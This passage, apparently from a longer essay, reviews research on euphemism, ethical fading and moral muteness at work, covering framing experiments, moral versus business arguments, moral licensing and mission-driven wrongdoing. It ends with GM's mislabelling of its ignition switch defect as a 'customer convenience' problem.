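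Speakers may also seem more trustworthy and moral to a group when they use its preferred words. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants, some of them on political language. For example, one side might describe relaxed ID requirements and more postal voting as expanding voting rights, and the other as reducing election security. Partisans considered speakers who used their own side's terms more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the changes neutrally. They considered speakers who used the other side's terms untrustworthy and immoral.

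Colleagues in a company who share an outlook may respond in a similar way to political partisans. An employee who replaces the company's usual term with a neutral description could then seem less trustworthy, even though the description is more accurate. This would give people a reason to keep using a euphemism even after they understand what it hides.

### Softer judgements and unnoticed issues

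Most of these experiments cannot show that a euphemism causes ethical fading. Asking participants to rate how serious a violation was made them think about whether something was wrong. In Gorodnicheva and colleagues' experiment, participants still rated the euphemistic stories as far more serious than the harmless ones, so they saw a moral issue even though the euphemism made it seem less serious. They were also judging other people's conduct, whereas ethical fading concerns one's own decisions.

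Gorodnicheva and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain to try to separate noticing a violation from evaluating it. They measured the N400, a response about 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit its context, and the P600, a later response associated with integrating a word's meaning into its context. Euphemisms produced a smaller P600 than plain words, but the N400 did not reliably differ. The researchers conclude that euphemisms mainly affect later evaluation rather than early detection of a violation.

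This is weak evidence that people detect a violation equally well under either wording. "Lie" and "conceal" both make sense in the sentence about the blood donor, so there was little reason for the N400 to differ. The P600 is also hard to interpret, because harmless words produced a larger one than euphemisms did. The researchers suggest this happened because harmless conduct stood out among so many violations. They did not preregister their analysis, and they excluded four of the 38 participants from the main comparison as outliers.

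### How measuring moral awareness can create it

Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver (2000) studied moral awareness. Their 291 participants worked in competitive intelligence, which means gathering information about rival companies, and read scenarios about doubtful conduct in that field. Moral wording made participants more likely to recognise a moral issue, as did serious consequences and a sense that others would consider the conduct wrong. Moral awareness is more relevant to ethical fading than a rating of seriousness, because fading concerns whether people see the issue at all.

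But researchers have no easy way to tell whether someone has seen a moral issue. As in the interviews with managers, asking people about ethics can make them think about it for the first time. In an experiment, this could hide a real difference between two wordings, because the question makes everyone morally aware just before the researchers measure their awareness.

Changing when researchers ask does not solve this, because asking before the decision may change it, and people asked afterwards may give an excuse that looks like ethical fading.

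Researchers can instead ask people to list the issues in a case, without mentioning ethics, and count how many list a moral one. This avoids prompting, but in workplace research a morally mute person sees the harm and leaves it off the list, so the researchers would record muteness as fading. People may also just repeat the wording of the case, for example by listing "stealing" after reading that an employee "stole" a rival's plans.

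Researchers can also divide people at random, so that some only make the decision and others only list the issues. That way, a question about ethics can't affect anyone's decision. Researchers can then learn whether a wording changes both awareness and conduct on average, but not whether the people who missed the issue are the ones who acted badly.

### How a weak penalty can make a decision seem like business

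People can come to frame a decision differently even when no one renames it. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, ran three studies of situations in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. Participants played managers deciding whether to keep to an industry agreement to clean factory emissions. In two of the studies, participants cooperated less under a weak system of inspections and fines than under none.

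This is surprising financially. Suppose cleaning its emissions costs a factory $100,000, and a manager who breaks the agreement has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $20,000 fine. The expected fine is $2,000, so breaking the agreement saves $98,000 on average, compared with $100,000 if there were no fine. A manager who cares only about money has slightly more reason to cheat when there is no fine, so adding one should not reduce cooperation.

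Tenbrunsel and Messick's explanation is that the fine changes what kind of decision people think they are making. In their second study, participants who faced sanctions were more likely to see a business decision and less likely to see an ethical one. A manager who faces a fine asks whether breaking the agreement is profitable instead of whether it is right, and breaking it is profitable when the fine is weak.

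According to City Ethics' *Institutional Corruption Conference IV*, Tenbrunsel said in a talk that people who think they are making a business decision weigh costs and benefits, while those who think they are making an ethical one consider fairness, harm and the greater good. *It's Just Business*, by Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, discusses how business and ethical frames differ and how this affects unethical behaviour. The two frames can overlap, as when a manager counts harm to the public among the costs.

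These studies are some of the best experimental evidence for fading because, unusually, they recorded both what people did and what kind of decision they thought they were making. The order of events is still uncertain, since participants might have decided to cheat and then called it business. Participants may also infer from a weak fine that the authorities do not consider the offence serious or that other companies are likely to cheat. Either belief could reduce cooperation among people who still see the moral issue.

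If Tenbrunsel and Messick are right, plain language alone will not prevent ethical fading. A company could describe a harm to users accurately and still lead staff to treat it as a business question by attaching a small penalty to it, such as a few points off a team's quality score.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

The best-known experiments on naming a decision use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli pilots play several rounds. They called the game the "Wall Street Game" for half the players and the "Community Game" for the other half, with the same rules and payoffs.

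A blogger's summary, *Paper - The name of the game* (2012), reports that first-round cooperation was at least 30 to 40 percentage points higher in the Community Game, among both students and pilots. Cooperation fell in later rounds but stayed higher under that name. People who knew the players could not usefully predict who would cooperate, and they expected the name to change cooperation by only 15 to 20 points. A manager who thinks that honest staff will behave well whatever a project is called may also be underestimating the effect of the name.

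The comparison does not show whether "Wall Street" made people more selfish, "Community" made them more cooperative, or both. Leaving the game unnamed may not provide a neutral comparison. *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2020) concludes that no description of a game is neutral, because the incentives themselves suggest what sort of situation it is. Researchers therefore cannot easily tell whether business wording hides a moral issue or moral wording draws attention to one that people would otherwise miss.

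Rees and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that the name of a game can activate moral concerns or make them fade. They also cite an experiment by Larrick and Blount in which players of the same game gave more when the instructions described their action as "claiming" an amount than when the instructions described it as accepting or rejecting an offer. These results don't show what the players thought about morality, and they have a simpler explanation.

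The name "Community Game" may lead players to cooperate by making them expect the other player to cooperate. Many people are willing to cooperate but do not want to be exploited, so they need some sign of what a stranger will do. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation in *Social framing effects* by calling the game either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game and varying how much players had to guess about each other.

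| Version of the game | If the name changes how much people want to cooperate | If the name changes what they expect of each other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players choose at once | More cooperation in the Community Game | More cooperation in the Community Game | More cooperation in the Community Game |
| Only one player controls their own choice | More cooperation in the Community Game | No difference | No difference |
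| One player chooses after the other | More cooperation in the Community Game | Little or no difference | No difference |

When only one player has a real choice, that player doesn't need to guess what the other will decide. When players take turns, the second player already knows what the first did, and the first knows that the second will see it. If the word "Community" had made people want to be good, it should have done so in all three versions. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name instead helps players coordinate by changing their beliefs about others.

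In *Do People Care about Social Context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used a simpler game, the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. They found that the framing of the game did not affect people's choices. This also counts against the idea that such labels change how much people care about others.

In newer studies, the effect of the name looks less dependable. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* used a repeated game in which some players moved before others and found the reverse of the classic result.

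In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community". The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed results for framing and finds that concern for others and beliefs about them predict cooperation.

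The studies that adjust for beliefs are less conclusive than Ellingsen and colleagues' experiment. People who already intend to contribute may expect others to do the same, so their stated beliefs may partly result from their intentions. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the game instead of relying on what players said they believed.

Guilt about letting the other player down does not explain Ellingsen and colleagues' results well, though it may matter elsewhere. In some economists' models, a player who thinks the other expects cooperation will feel guilty about refusing, so a name could change behaviour by changing that belief. But the other player still has expectations when only one player has a choice, and the effect of the name disappeared in that case.

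A game's name can change how people play, but the direction of the change depends on the game. There is stronger evidence that names change what players expect of each other than that they cause ethical fading, in which people stop seeing the moral issue. In a workplace, staff who hear a meeting described as a "business review" may expect colleagues to put revenue first and decide that raising a harm is pointless. They would still see the moral issue but keep quiet about it, which is silence or moral muteness rather than fading. The remedy would be to show them that others share the concern.

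The games are also a poor match for some decisions. A player who refuses to cooperate may only be protecting themselves from another player who could do the same to them. A manager who approves a harmful feature affects users who have no comparable power over the manager, so expectations about what users will do cannot explain the choice, though expectations about colleagues or competitors could.

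### What experiments on self-deception can establish

Rees and colleagues argue that fading could also explain results that others attribute to deliberate cheating. In an experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators misrepresented their information more often when they could win $100 than when they could win $1. This difference is consistent with negotiators deciding that lying was worth it, but also with the larger prize making them think about themselves and lose sight of the other person.

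Kern and Chugh's work on losses is more suggestive. Negotiators who stood to lose something were more likely to lie and to seek insider information than those who stood to gain, but only under time pressure. Kern and Chugh conclude that the response is automatic. But a liar may still recognise an automatic lie as a lie, so speed alone does not show that the moral side of the decision has faded.

Rees and colleagues also describe an exercise in which people play an investment adviser and recommend one of four funds. Most choose the one whose high and remarkably steady returns are copied from a fund that invested with Madoff. Rees and colleagues say that the impossibility of such returns fades from people's minds. The exercise avoids asking anyone about ethics, but participants may choose this fund without deceiving themselves. Some may never have known that the returns were impossible, and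 others may have known but not thought of it.

Tenbrunsel and Messick's theory says that ethical fading stems from self-deception, so it matters whether experiments can detect self-deception. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes the first attempt, by Gur and Sackheim in 1979. Their strict standard required a person to hold two contradictory beliefs at once, be unaware of doing so, and have a motive for it.

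Gur and Sackheim recorded people's voices, then played them thirty clips and asked which were their own. They also measured skin conductance, which rises more when people hear themselves than when they hear others. It rose about as much when people failed to recognise their own voice as when they recognised it. Gur and Sackheim took this to mean that those who failed had still identified the voice unconsciously. In another experiment, people whose self-esteem the researchers had lowered were more likely to attribute their own voice to someone else, which suggests that the mistake was motivated.

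The experiment is ingenious, but a skin reaction may not be a belief. The body might respond to a familiar sound before the person has formed any view about whose voice it is. Failing to recognise a recording is also very different from failing to see that one's work harms somebody.

Moore writes that most later research does not show two contradictory beliefs held at once. It shows ways in which people protect a good opinion of themselves. They pay attention selectively, interpret their conduct generously and remember it inaccurately. Some of these experiments are quite convincing on their own terms:

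- Ditto and Lopez had people wait for a test strip to change colour. People waited 60% longer when they believed a change meant good health than when they believed it meant disease.
- Quattrone and Tversky told people that tolerance of cold water revealed whether they had a healthy heart. In a second test, 71% changed how long they kept an arm in the water in the direction that meant good health, and most denied trying to.
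- Ehrich and Irwin found that people asked for too little information about the ethics of a product they wanted, if they cared about that information.

The last result resembles the case of a director who would rather not see the dependence data. People who avoid information for this reason must suspect what it contains, so they still have some awareness of the issue. The cold-water experiment comes closer to real self-deception, but the researchers had to rely on participants' word that they had not tried to influence the result. People have an obvious reason to deny cheating on a test of their own health.

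Moore also tells of an MBA student who wrote that theft was always wrong but took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. The student called this "a new Starbucks purchasing policy" and described it as retaliation against a greedy company. When Moore pointed out the contradiction, the student insisted that it was not theft and seemed sincere. If so, the euphemism seems to have kept the student from applying that principle. But justifying the habit as retaliation suggests the student had some awareness that it needed defending.

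Shalvi and colleagues' dice experiment raises the same difficulty. Participants earned more money for reporting a higher roll. Some rolled once, while others rolled several times but were told to report only the first result. People lied more when they had extra rolls, especially if one of those rolls was high. They could report a number they had really seen, which may have felt less dishonest than inventing one. But people who had completely lost sight of the moral issue would not have needed an excuse, and would have lied just as readily after a single roll.

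## Studies of moral, business and mission arguments at work

Employees who put a moral concern in business terms usually expect managers to respond better to it. Sonenshein's 2006 experiment with students could not test whether they are right. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019), which Sonenshein co-wrote, tried to test this by studying how employees persuade managers to take up social issues such as protecting the environment, expanding health care or curbing poverty.

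### Whether moral arguments persuade managers

The American Psychological Association's press release *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality and mission* (2019) describes three surveys and one experiment by Mayer and colleagues. The researchers counted an employee as successful if the manager put time, money, attention or other resources into the issue.

| Participants | What they did | What worked best |
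|---|---|---|
| 141 working adults | Recalled raising a social issue with management and how they argued | Moral language linked to the company's values |
| 88 pairs of employees and managers | Employees reported their arguments, and managers rated them and reported the response | Moral language linked to the company's mission |
| 170 adults | Imagined supervising at a manufacturer and read an employee's case for a green technology | Economic language |
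| 305 pairs of employees and managers | Recalled a real attempt, and managers reported what they put into the issue | Moral language linked to the company's values |

Mayer and colleagues call the link between an argument and the company's values or mission "fit". Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which would persuade managers at a water utility more easily than managers at a paper mill. Suppose the chatbot company says it exists to help lonely people. The product manager could say that the feature is wrong, or that it makes lonely people lonelier when the company promised to help them. The surveys suggest that the second argument would work better. Mayer thinks the first could backfire, because moral language without fit "highlights the irrelevance of the issue to the organization's core agenda".

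The surveys suggest that business language made little difference either way. Mayer (2016) reported no effect for the business case and sometimes a positive one for the moral case in *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, a talk given three years before the research was published. The differences were not large. The talk's chart compares moral language with and without fit, and its whole vertical axis covers one point on the rating scale.

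Surveys like these cannot easily separate the effect of an argument from the circumstances in which people chose it. An employee who knows that the boss already cares about clean water will feel freer to call it a moral issue, and will also be more likely to get the money. In the first survey, the same person reported both the argument and its success, so people who remembered a success fondly may also have remembered using more moral language than they did. The paired surveys are less prone to this bias because the managers reported the outcome.

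The experiment avoids both problems because the researchers supplied the arguments. In it, the economic argument did better than the moral one. Mayer suggests that participants, who had to imagine being supervisors, relied on a belief that managers should decide based on the bottom line. This may be right, but real managers can hold the same belief, particularly new ones who want to look competent. The article presents the experiment as support for its claim about fit. The result is consistent with that claim if the moral argument did better with fit than without it but still did worse than the economic argument.

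Some chief executives describe their role in the same way. In 2015 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, cancelled its events in Indiana in protest at a state religious freedom law. Mayer quotes him as saying that he deliberately made a business case rather than a moral one, because "I'm a CEO. I'm not a pastor or politician". By contrast, when religious groups boycotted Starbucks for supporting gay marriage, Howard Schultz said that it was not an economic decision. Both men were defending positions they had already taken and had the power to take, so neither needed to persuade a boss.

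Mayer and colleagues also found that moral language with fit worked by making managers expect to feel guilty if they refused, not by inspiring them to do good. If so, translating a moral concern into business or product language removes the part that moves the manager. A director who turns down a request to fix a "retention quality risk" has no reason to feel guilty. But relying on guilt could also hurt the speaker. The managers Bird and Waters studied thought that moral talk threatened harmony, and a boss who gives in to avoid guilt may not welcome the next conversation.

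The issues in these surveys, which included gifts to local charities, disaster relief, and race and gender in the workplace, are quite different from a warning about a dangerous product. The employees mostly wanted their company to do something extra, whereas an employee who objects to a launch wants the company to give something up, often something that colleagues have worked on for months. A manager who would gladly sponsor a clean water campaign could respond very differently to such an objection.

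### How practical reasons make a speaker look

Even an argument that works can mislead listeners about how much the speaker cares. Kreps and Monin (2014), in *Core Values Versus Common Sense*, ran five experiments in which people read statements by political leaders, business leaders or ordinary people. Some speakers justified their view by its costs and benefits, some by rights and duties, and some gave no reason. Participants rated, among other things, whether the speaker's attitude was "tied to core moral values and beliefs".

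Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kreps illustrates the contrast with two arguments against the death penalty. The first is that it is expensive and does not deter crime, and the second is that nobody has the right to end a criminal's life. Participants thought that speakers who made the first kind of argument based their views less on morality, and therefore considered them less committed and less authentic.

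Giving a practical reason for a moral position, even a good one, can make the position seem less moral. In one experiment, participants rated lines from US presidents' State of the Union addresses, and gave slightly but reliably higher moral ratings to lines with no justification than to lines that cited consequences. One of the lines citing consequences promised that letting older people buy into Medicare, the public health insurance programme, would add nothing to the deficit and bring them peace of mind.

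This matters for the hypothesis that one person's moral muteness leads to another's ethical fading. The director who reads "retention quality risk" may wrongly infer that the product manager does not feel strongly and would accept a refusal. The manager would have caused this mistake by choosing that phrase to be persuasive.

The result also applies beyond business language, because Kreps and Monin's category of consequences includes harm to people. A product manager who says "we have no right to do this to lonely people" would probably seem more morally committed than one who says "this will leave a fifth of them lonelier". Yet the director would learn more from the second statement. Professional risk assessors usually talk about how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect, so listeners might underestimate their moral concern even if they never put it in commercial terms.

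Kreps and Monin measured impressions of speakers, but not what anyone then decided. Seeming less morally committed can also be useful. Kreps advises people to avoid a moral stance if they may need to change their minds, since audiences will expect them to keep to it. An engineer with an early and uncertain result about a model might sensibly take that advice.

Moral language can make colleagues harder to work with, too. *Tamar Admati Kreps*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business profile of Kreps's research, describes a study in which participants read about an organisation that declined to pay for a franchisee's new parking lot. The lot emitted a harmful chemical in one version, while in the other it smelled bad and drove away customers and staff. Participants then read about a coworker who approved of the decision but had no influence over it, and they judged the coworker more harshly in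 the chemical version.

Kreps takes this as evidence that moral disagreements damage relations in a way that business disagreements do not. That fits what the managers in Bird and Waters' study said about colleagues who ostracised them. But the two versions of the story differ in facts as well as framing. Approving of leaving a harmful chemical in place is arguably worse than tolerating a smell, so the harsher judgement could be a fair response to the chemical. A better test would keep the chemical in both versions and describe it as a moral wrong in one and a business liability in the other.

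### The business case for diversity

Translation can also affect people other than the manager it is meant to persuade. The best evidence comes from research on how companies explain why they want a diverse workforce. A "business case" presents diversity as good for the company's performance, and a "fairness case" presents it as the right thing to do. In *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, Georgeac and Rattan (2023) used an algorithm to classify Fortune 500 companies' explanations and found that the business case was far more common than the fairness case.

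They then ran five experiments on how members of underrepresented groups respond. In one, they randomly assigned 151 LGBTQ+ professionals to read either a company's business case or its fairness case. Those who read the business case expected to feel less belonging at the company and were less attracted to it as a result. A study of 371 job seekers in science and technology found a similar pattern among women but not among men, and another with 509 participants found it again among women. Two more studies, with 480 and 1,019 participants, tested African American students' sense of belonging, and the larger one also tested white participants.

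Georgeac and Rattan attribute the effect to social identity threat, the worry that others will see and judge you as a member of your group. When a company says it wants women because they improve results, each woman may wonder whether her own results will be good enough. In the study of 480 participants, African American students also responded worse to the business case than to a control condition with neither argument. Kreps and Monin's experiments likewise found that giving a practical reason could be worse than giving none.

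Companies' current staff seem to respond in a similar way. Catalyst's *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives* reports that employees were more likely to intend to stay at organisations that used the fairness case more, and less likely to if their organisation used the business case more. However, greater use of the business case was associated with slightly better experiences of inclusion. These are all associations, and employees may intend to stay at companies that argue from fairness because those companies treat people more fairly.

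Mayer's talk also covered three studies of how a company's reasons for valuing diversity affect managers' hiring. The business case worked better with white men, and the moral case with women and members of minorities. A junior employee who knows only that the boss is a white man might therefore be right to use the business argument in a memo, but colleagues from minorities who read it might feel less welcome.

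A document at an AI company could have the same two audiences. If the product manager argues that dependent users will eventually cancel their subscriptions, the director may be persuaded, but a colleague with the same moral worry may conclude that nobody else shares it. This is an inference from the diversity experiments, whose participants were mostly outsiders considering whether to join a company. The argument in those experiments was about people like the participants, whereas users harmed by a chatbot do not usually read review documents.

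These findings best support translating moral concerns into business language when the manager does not share the value in question, when the issue has no clear connection to what the company says it stands for, or when the speaker wants to keep a disagreement from becoming personal. Translation is riskier when the speaker needs to show conviction or when people who share the concern are also listening. Most of the drawbacks come from removing the moral reason, which Sonenshein calls subtracting, rather than from adding a business one, which he calls embellishing. The Medicare line suggests that adding a business reason may have drawbacks too. Staff at AI companies face the same choice when they describe safety problems as product problems.

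### Good works and moral licence

Leaders, like employees, use moral language at work, often to present the company's work as serving a good cause. In *Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, Van Zant and Moore (2015) found that people supported an organisation's policies more when its leader gave moral reasons than when the leader gave practical ones, because the moral reasons made the leader seem to have a better character.

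Moral reasons may also protect a leader when things go wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* describes a scenario in which a chief executive promised staff a raise. Some participants read that the raise was only fair, and others that it would keep staff productive and stop them leaving. All then learned that unexpected economic difficulties had forced the executive to withdraw the raise. The moral justification helped shield the executive from a backlash.

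That kind of credit could make a mission-driven company's leaders harder to criticise, since staff would be slower to blame them for a broken promise. But the executive in the scenario had a good excuse. Kreps has worked on the opposite possibility, that people judge a leader more harshly for reversing a position first stated in moral terms. Both ideas could be true if people excuse a leader who seems to have been prevented from keeping a promise, but not one who seems to have stopped wanting to keep it.

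Mission language might also change how staff behave. List and Momeni (2021) tested something close to this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a field experiment in which they acted as an employer and hired more than 1,500 workers. They introduced corporate social responsibility, meaning good works by the firm, for only some workers. 24% more workers shirked their main duties when it was introduced.

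For example, if 25 out of every 100 workers would have shirked anyway, a 24% increase would raise that number to 31. Most workers would behave no differently, but the result would disappoint a firm that expected its good works to improve morale.

List and Momeni explain the result by moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to do something bad. This differs from Bandura's moral justification because people need not believe that the bad act serves a good cause. The worker who skips part of the job does not think that skipping it helps the charity. At the chatbot company, a manager influenced by moral licensing might think "we do so much for lonely people that this one feature hardly matters", while a manager using moral justification might think "we need this feature to reach more lonely people".

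The experiment's strengths are that the researchers controlled which workers learned of the good works and observed how workers behaved in a paid job. It is less clear that licensing explains the results. List and Momeni write only that the pattern across their treatments is consistent with it. Workers might also have inferred that a generous employer would be lenient about poor work or could afford the loss. Either belief could increase shirking even if no worker felt morally entitled to shirk.

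Shirking also differs considerably from endangering the public. The workers cheated the firm for their own gain, whereas an employee who approves an unsafe product is usually working harder for the company, and the harm falls on outsiders. The experiment also concerned good works done alongside the business. At a company that presents its product as the good work, staff cannot so easily separate the good deed from the bad one it seems to excuse.

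### Wrongdoing on the company's behalf

Wrongdoing meant to help an employer is more relevant to risky products. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, studied this conduct, which they called "unethical pro-organizational behavior". An employee who lies to placate a customer is an example. According to KSL's *Professor*, a news report on the work, most ethics research had instead looked at employees who harm the company, for example by stealing funds or sabotaging a boss.

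Umphress and colleagues expected wrongdoing on an organisation's behalf among people who identify strongly with it, which roughly means that they feel its successes and failures as their own. They expected the link to be stronger among people who believe in repaying those who treat them well. In two field studies, identification was linked to such wrongdoing among employees who held this belief strongly.

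The combination suggests that devotion alone is not enough to lead employees to mislead customers. An employee may be proud to work somewhere and still refuse to do it, but one who also feels indebted to the company has a reason to see misleading customers as a way of repaying the company. A company that treats its staff generously and also encourages them to build their lives around it may therefore be creating both feelings, probably without meaning to.

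The studies cannot establish that identifying with an employer causes the wrongdoing, because the researchers did not control who identified with their employer. People who have already bent rules for a company might come to identify with it more to make sense of what they did. Umphress and colleagues also measured attachment to an organisation, not belief in its mission. The two often go together at a mission-driven company, but someone can be devoted to curing a disease without caring which company cures it.

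In BYU News, Bingham connects the research to mission more directly by calling Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, "a classic example of a high-functioning, high-mission, strong-values organization". The example shows that a strong sense of mission does not prevent fraud, but not that mission contributed to it, since many companies with similarly grand values never commit fraud.

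Umphress and Bingham (2011) later proposed that identification might lead to wrongdoing through neutralisation, which they define as "the process by which the moral content of unethical actions is overlooked". This is very close to ethical fading, so loyalty could be one of the causes of fading. The proposal remains theoretical, and moral justification could explain the same conduct.

Strong attachment to an organisation might also keep people quiet. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of research on the harms of identification, discusses earlier work by Dukerich and colleagues on "over-identification", in which almost all of a person's needs come to depend on belonging to the organisation. According to the review, such people may suppress feelings of dissent and support unethical conduct. An employee in this position could have a clear moral concern but neither state it nor translate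 it into business or mission language, because objecting would mean questioning something they need.

Staff at some mission-driven businesses seem to lose sight of a conflict that outsiders find obvious. *Whence Paradox?* (Child, 2019) studied people in fair trade and socially responsible investing, two fields that try to do good by making money. Scholars and critics tend to regard such work as paradoxical, but most of the practitioners did not. Child argues that they "frame away" the difficulties that could make it seem paradoxical.

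This could be ethical fading, but the practitioners may also be right. If selling more coffee means more income for the farmers who grow it, then money and mission usually agree, and employees have little reason to dwell on a conflict. The anthropologist raised the same difficulty about advertisers. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by studying how practitioners respond when the aims conflict, for instance when a cheaper supplier would raise profits but hurt the farmers. Practitioners who have learned to treat the two aims as one may be slow to notice such a conflict.

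### Staff who hold leaders to the company's values

People can use the same mission to excuse conduct or to object to it. *When Company Values Backfire* (Edmondson and Cha, 2002) describes a chief executive who tried to promote strong values and found that employees used them to judge his decisions. When he decided to expand the company, staff saw it as a sign of greed.

The company was a small advertising firm that the researchers call Maverick. The legal business blog Adam Smith, Esq. quotes their observation that many employees named the firm's values as the best thing about it. The same employees said the worst thing was that the chief executive, who had written those values himself, failed to live up to them.

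Edmondson and Cha attribute this to "value expansion". Employees accept a stated value and then apply it to situations the leader never had in mind. One of Maverick's values was "a sense of community". A leader might mean that people should be friendly and help each other, but an employee could reasonably take it to cover pay, promotion or the size of the firm. Each then thinks the other has departed from what they agreed.

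Stated values thus seem to have increased moral awareness at Maverick, at least about the chief executive. Staff saw decisions about growth as moral decisions when they could have seen them as ordinary business. This is the opposite of the ethical fading that mission language is feared to cause. The values also let staff express their complaint in terms the chief executive could not easily reject. Mayer and colleagues found this sort of fit persuasive.

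It is less certain that the values helped anyone to dissent openly. Edmondson and Cha advise leaders to work hard at inviting discussion and seeking honest feedback, which would hardly be necessary if employees were already telling them what they thought. The researchers describe disenchanted staff who conclude that a leader is a hypocrite and lose faith, which an employee can do without ever raising the matter. Staff shared their views with the researchers, much as Bird and Waters' managers did, so the values may have helped them judge their leaders privately without giving them an argument to make openly.

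The employees may also have misinterpreted the chief executive's intentions, as Edmondson and Cha think they did. A firm can grow for many reasons besides greed. A charge of hypocrisy based on expanded values can lead people to argue about the leader's character instead of asking what the firm's expansion would do. Somebody worried about the chatbot feature could similarly spend a meeting arguing over whether the founders are sincere and never discuss the dependence figures.

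### When a mission is an excuse and when it is a standard

Maverick and the loyal wrongdoers may differ partly because of who seemed to gain. Maverick's staff thought the growth served the chief executive, so the decision appeared to conflict with the mission. An employee who misleads a customer to help the company can equate the company's success with the mission's, and so may see no conflict. If this is right, employees will more readily cite a mission to oppose a leader's bonus than to oppose an early launch that benefits everyone on the team. No study here compared the two situations directly.

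What employees are loyal to probably matters as well. Those who feel indebted to the company have a reason to protect it, while those attached to a stated value have a reason to criticise the company when it falls short. In one of Van Zant and Moore's experiments, people's beliefs about a leader's private motives influenced their support more than the leader's public position did. Leaders whom staff trust will therefore benefit more from moral language, including when they use it to excuse something.

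A precise mission is easier to use as a standard, because anyone can check a promise such as paying farmers a minimum price. But a vague mission can be used as a standard too, as well as an excuse. The vagueness of Maverick's values allowed staff to apply them to the chief executive. The outcome may depend on who has the authority to decide what a vague mission means. As Jackall's managers would have predicted, that is usually the leader. Employees then need somewhere to dispute the leader's interpretation, such as a meeting where people can discuss a decision before it is final.

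None of this research took place in a workplace where employees believed their own product might be catastrophic. Such a belief would strengthen both effects. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. An employee who thinks a system is unsafe can appeal to that mission, and can more plausibly claim that the concern fits the company's purpose than someone asking a paper mill to support clean water. A colleague can reply that a delay would let a less careful company get there first, which would be worse for humanity. Both would be making moral arguments and could be sincere.

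That exchange differs from the ones Mayer and colleagues studied, in which one person made a moral argument to someone with a budget to consider. Here a listener has to know how dangerous the system is, how likely the other company is to build it, and whether a delay would change that, because they cannot decide by asking which argument better fits the mission. A mission can make people feel obliged to answer those questions, or it can make them so confident in the company's purpose that they stop asking.

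## Organisations where safety or honesty was given another name

Nobody could die because of the wording in the experiments and surveys, but investigators of real failures have sometimes recovered the words people used while making decisions about deadly products or serious abuse. The wording in such cases may have caused the failure, recorded a mistake already made, or protected the organisation from lawsuits and regulators.

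### General Motors' ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because of a faulty ignition switch. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses.

The switch turned so easily that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position. This stalled the car, cut the power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags.

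GM's engineers knew from the start of production that the Cobalt could stall. One stalled on a GM test track in 2004 when the driver's knee grazed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes a quality manager who had a car stall while he was driving it and still considered the problem a matter of convenience. GM kept labelling the problem "customer convenience", according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*

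Valukas (2014), in his US Senate subcommittee testimony *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, attributes this label to an engineering mistake. The engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key turned.

The label then determined which rules applied. GM staff told Valukas that cost should not affect whether they fixed a safety problem, according to passages of his report quoted in *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. Convenience problems had no such protection, so committees debated whether each possible fix was worth the money. Valukas (2014) writes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that in March 2005 engineers offered one committee two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. GM turned down some changes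 that year as "not an acceptable business case", according to company documents described in The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014).

The label also kept the switch outside recall law. Under US law, a carmaker that decides a defect is related to safety must notify owners, and must notify the regulator within five working days. The *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets out these duties. For a convenience problem, GM could advise its dealers instead. In February 2005, it told them that the cars could stall and that customers should take unnecessary items off their key rings.

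| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2002 | An engineer approves a switch far below GM's own specification |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers investigate the stalls and committees debate the cost of fixes |
| 2006 | The same engineer strengthens the switch but keeps the old part number, which hides the change |
| 2007 | GM staff begin to notice airbags failing in Cobalts, and people outside GM connect this with the switch |
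| 2011 | GM staff see a pattern and suspect the switch, and outside lawyers warn of punitive damages |
| April 2013 | GM learns that an expert working for a plaintiff has found the hidden change |
| December 2013 | A recall committee meets without information about the deaths and postpones a decision |
| February 2014 | GM starts the recall, which grows to 2.19 million cars in the United States within weeks |

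GM at first acknowledged at least 13 deaths. By the time the settlement ended, Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) gave the toll as 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

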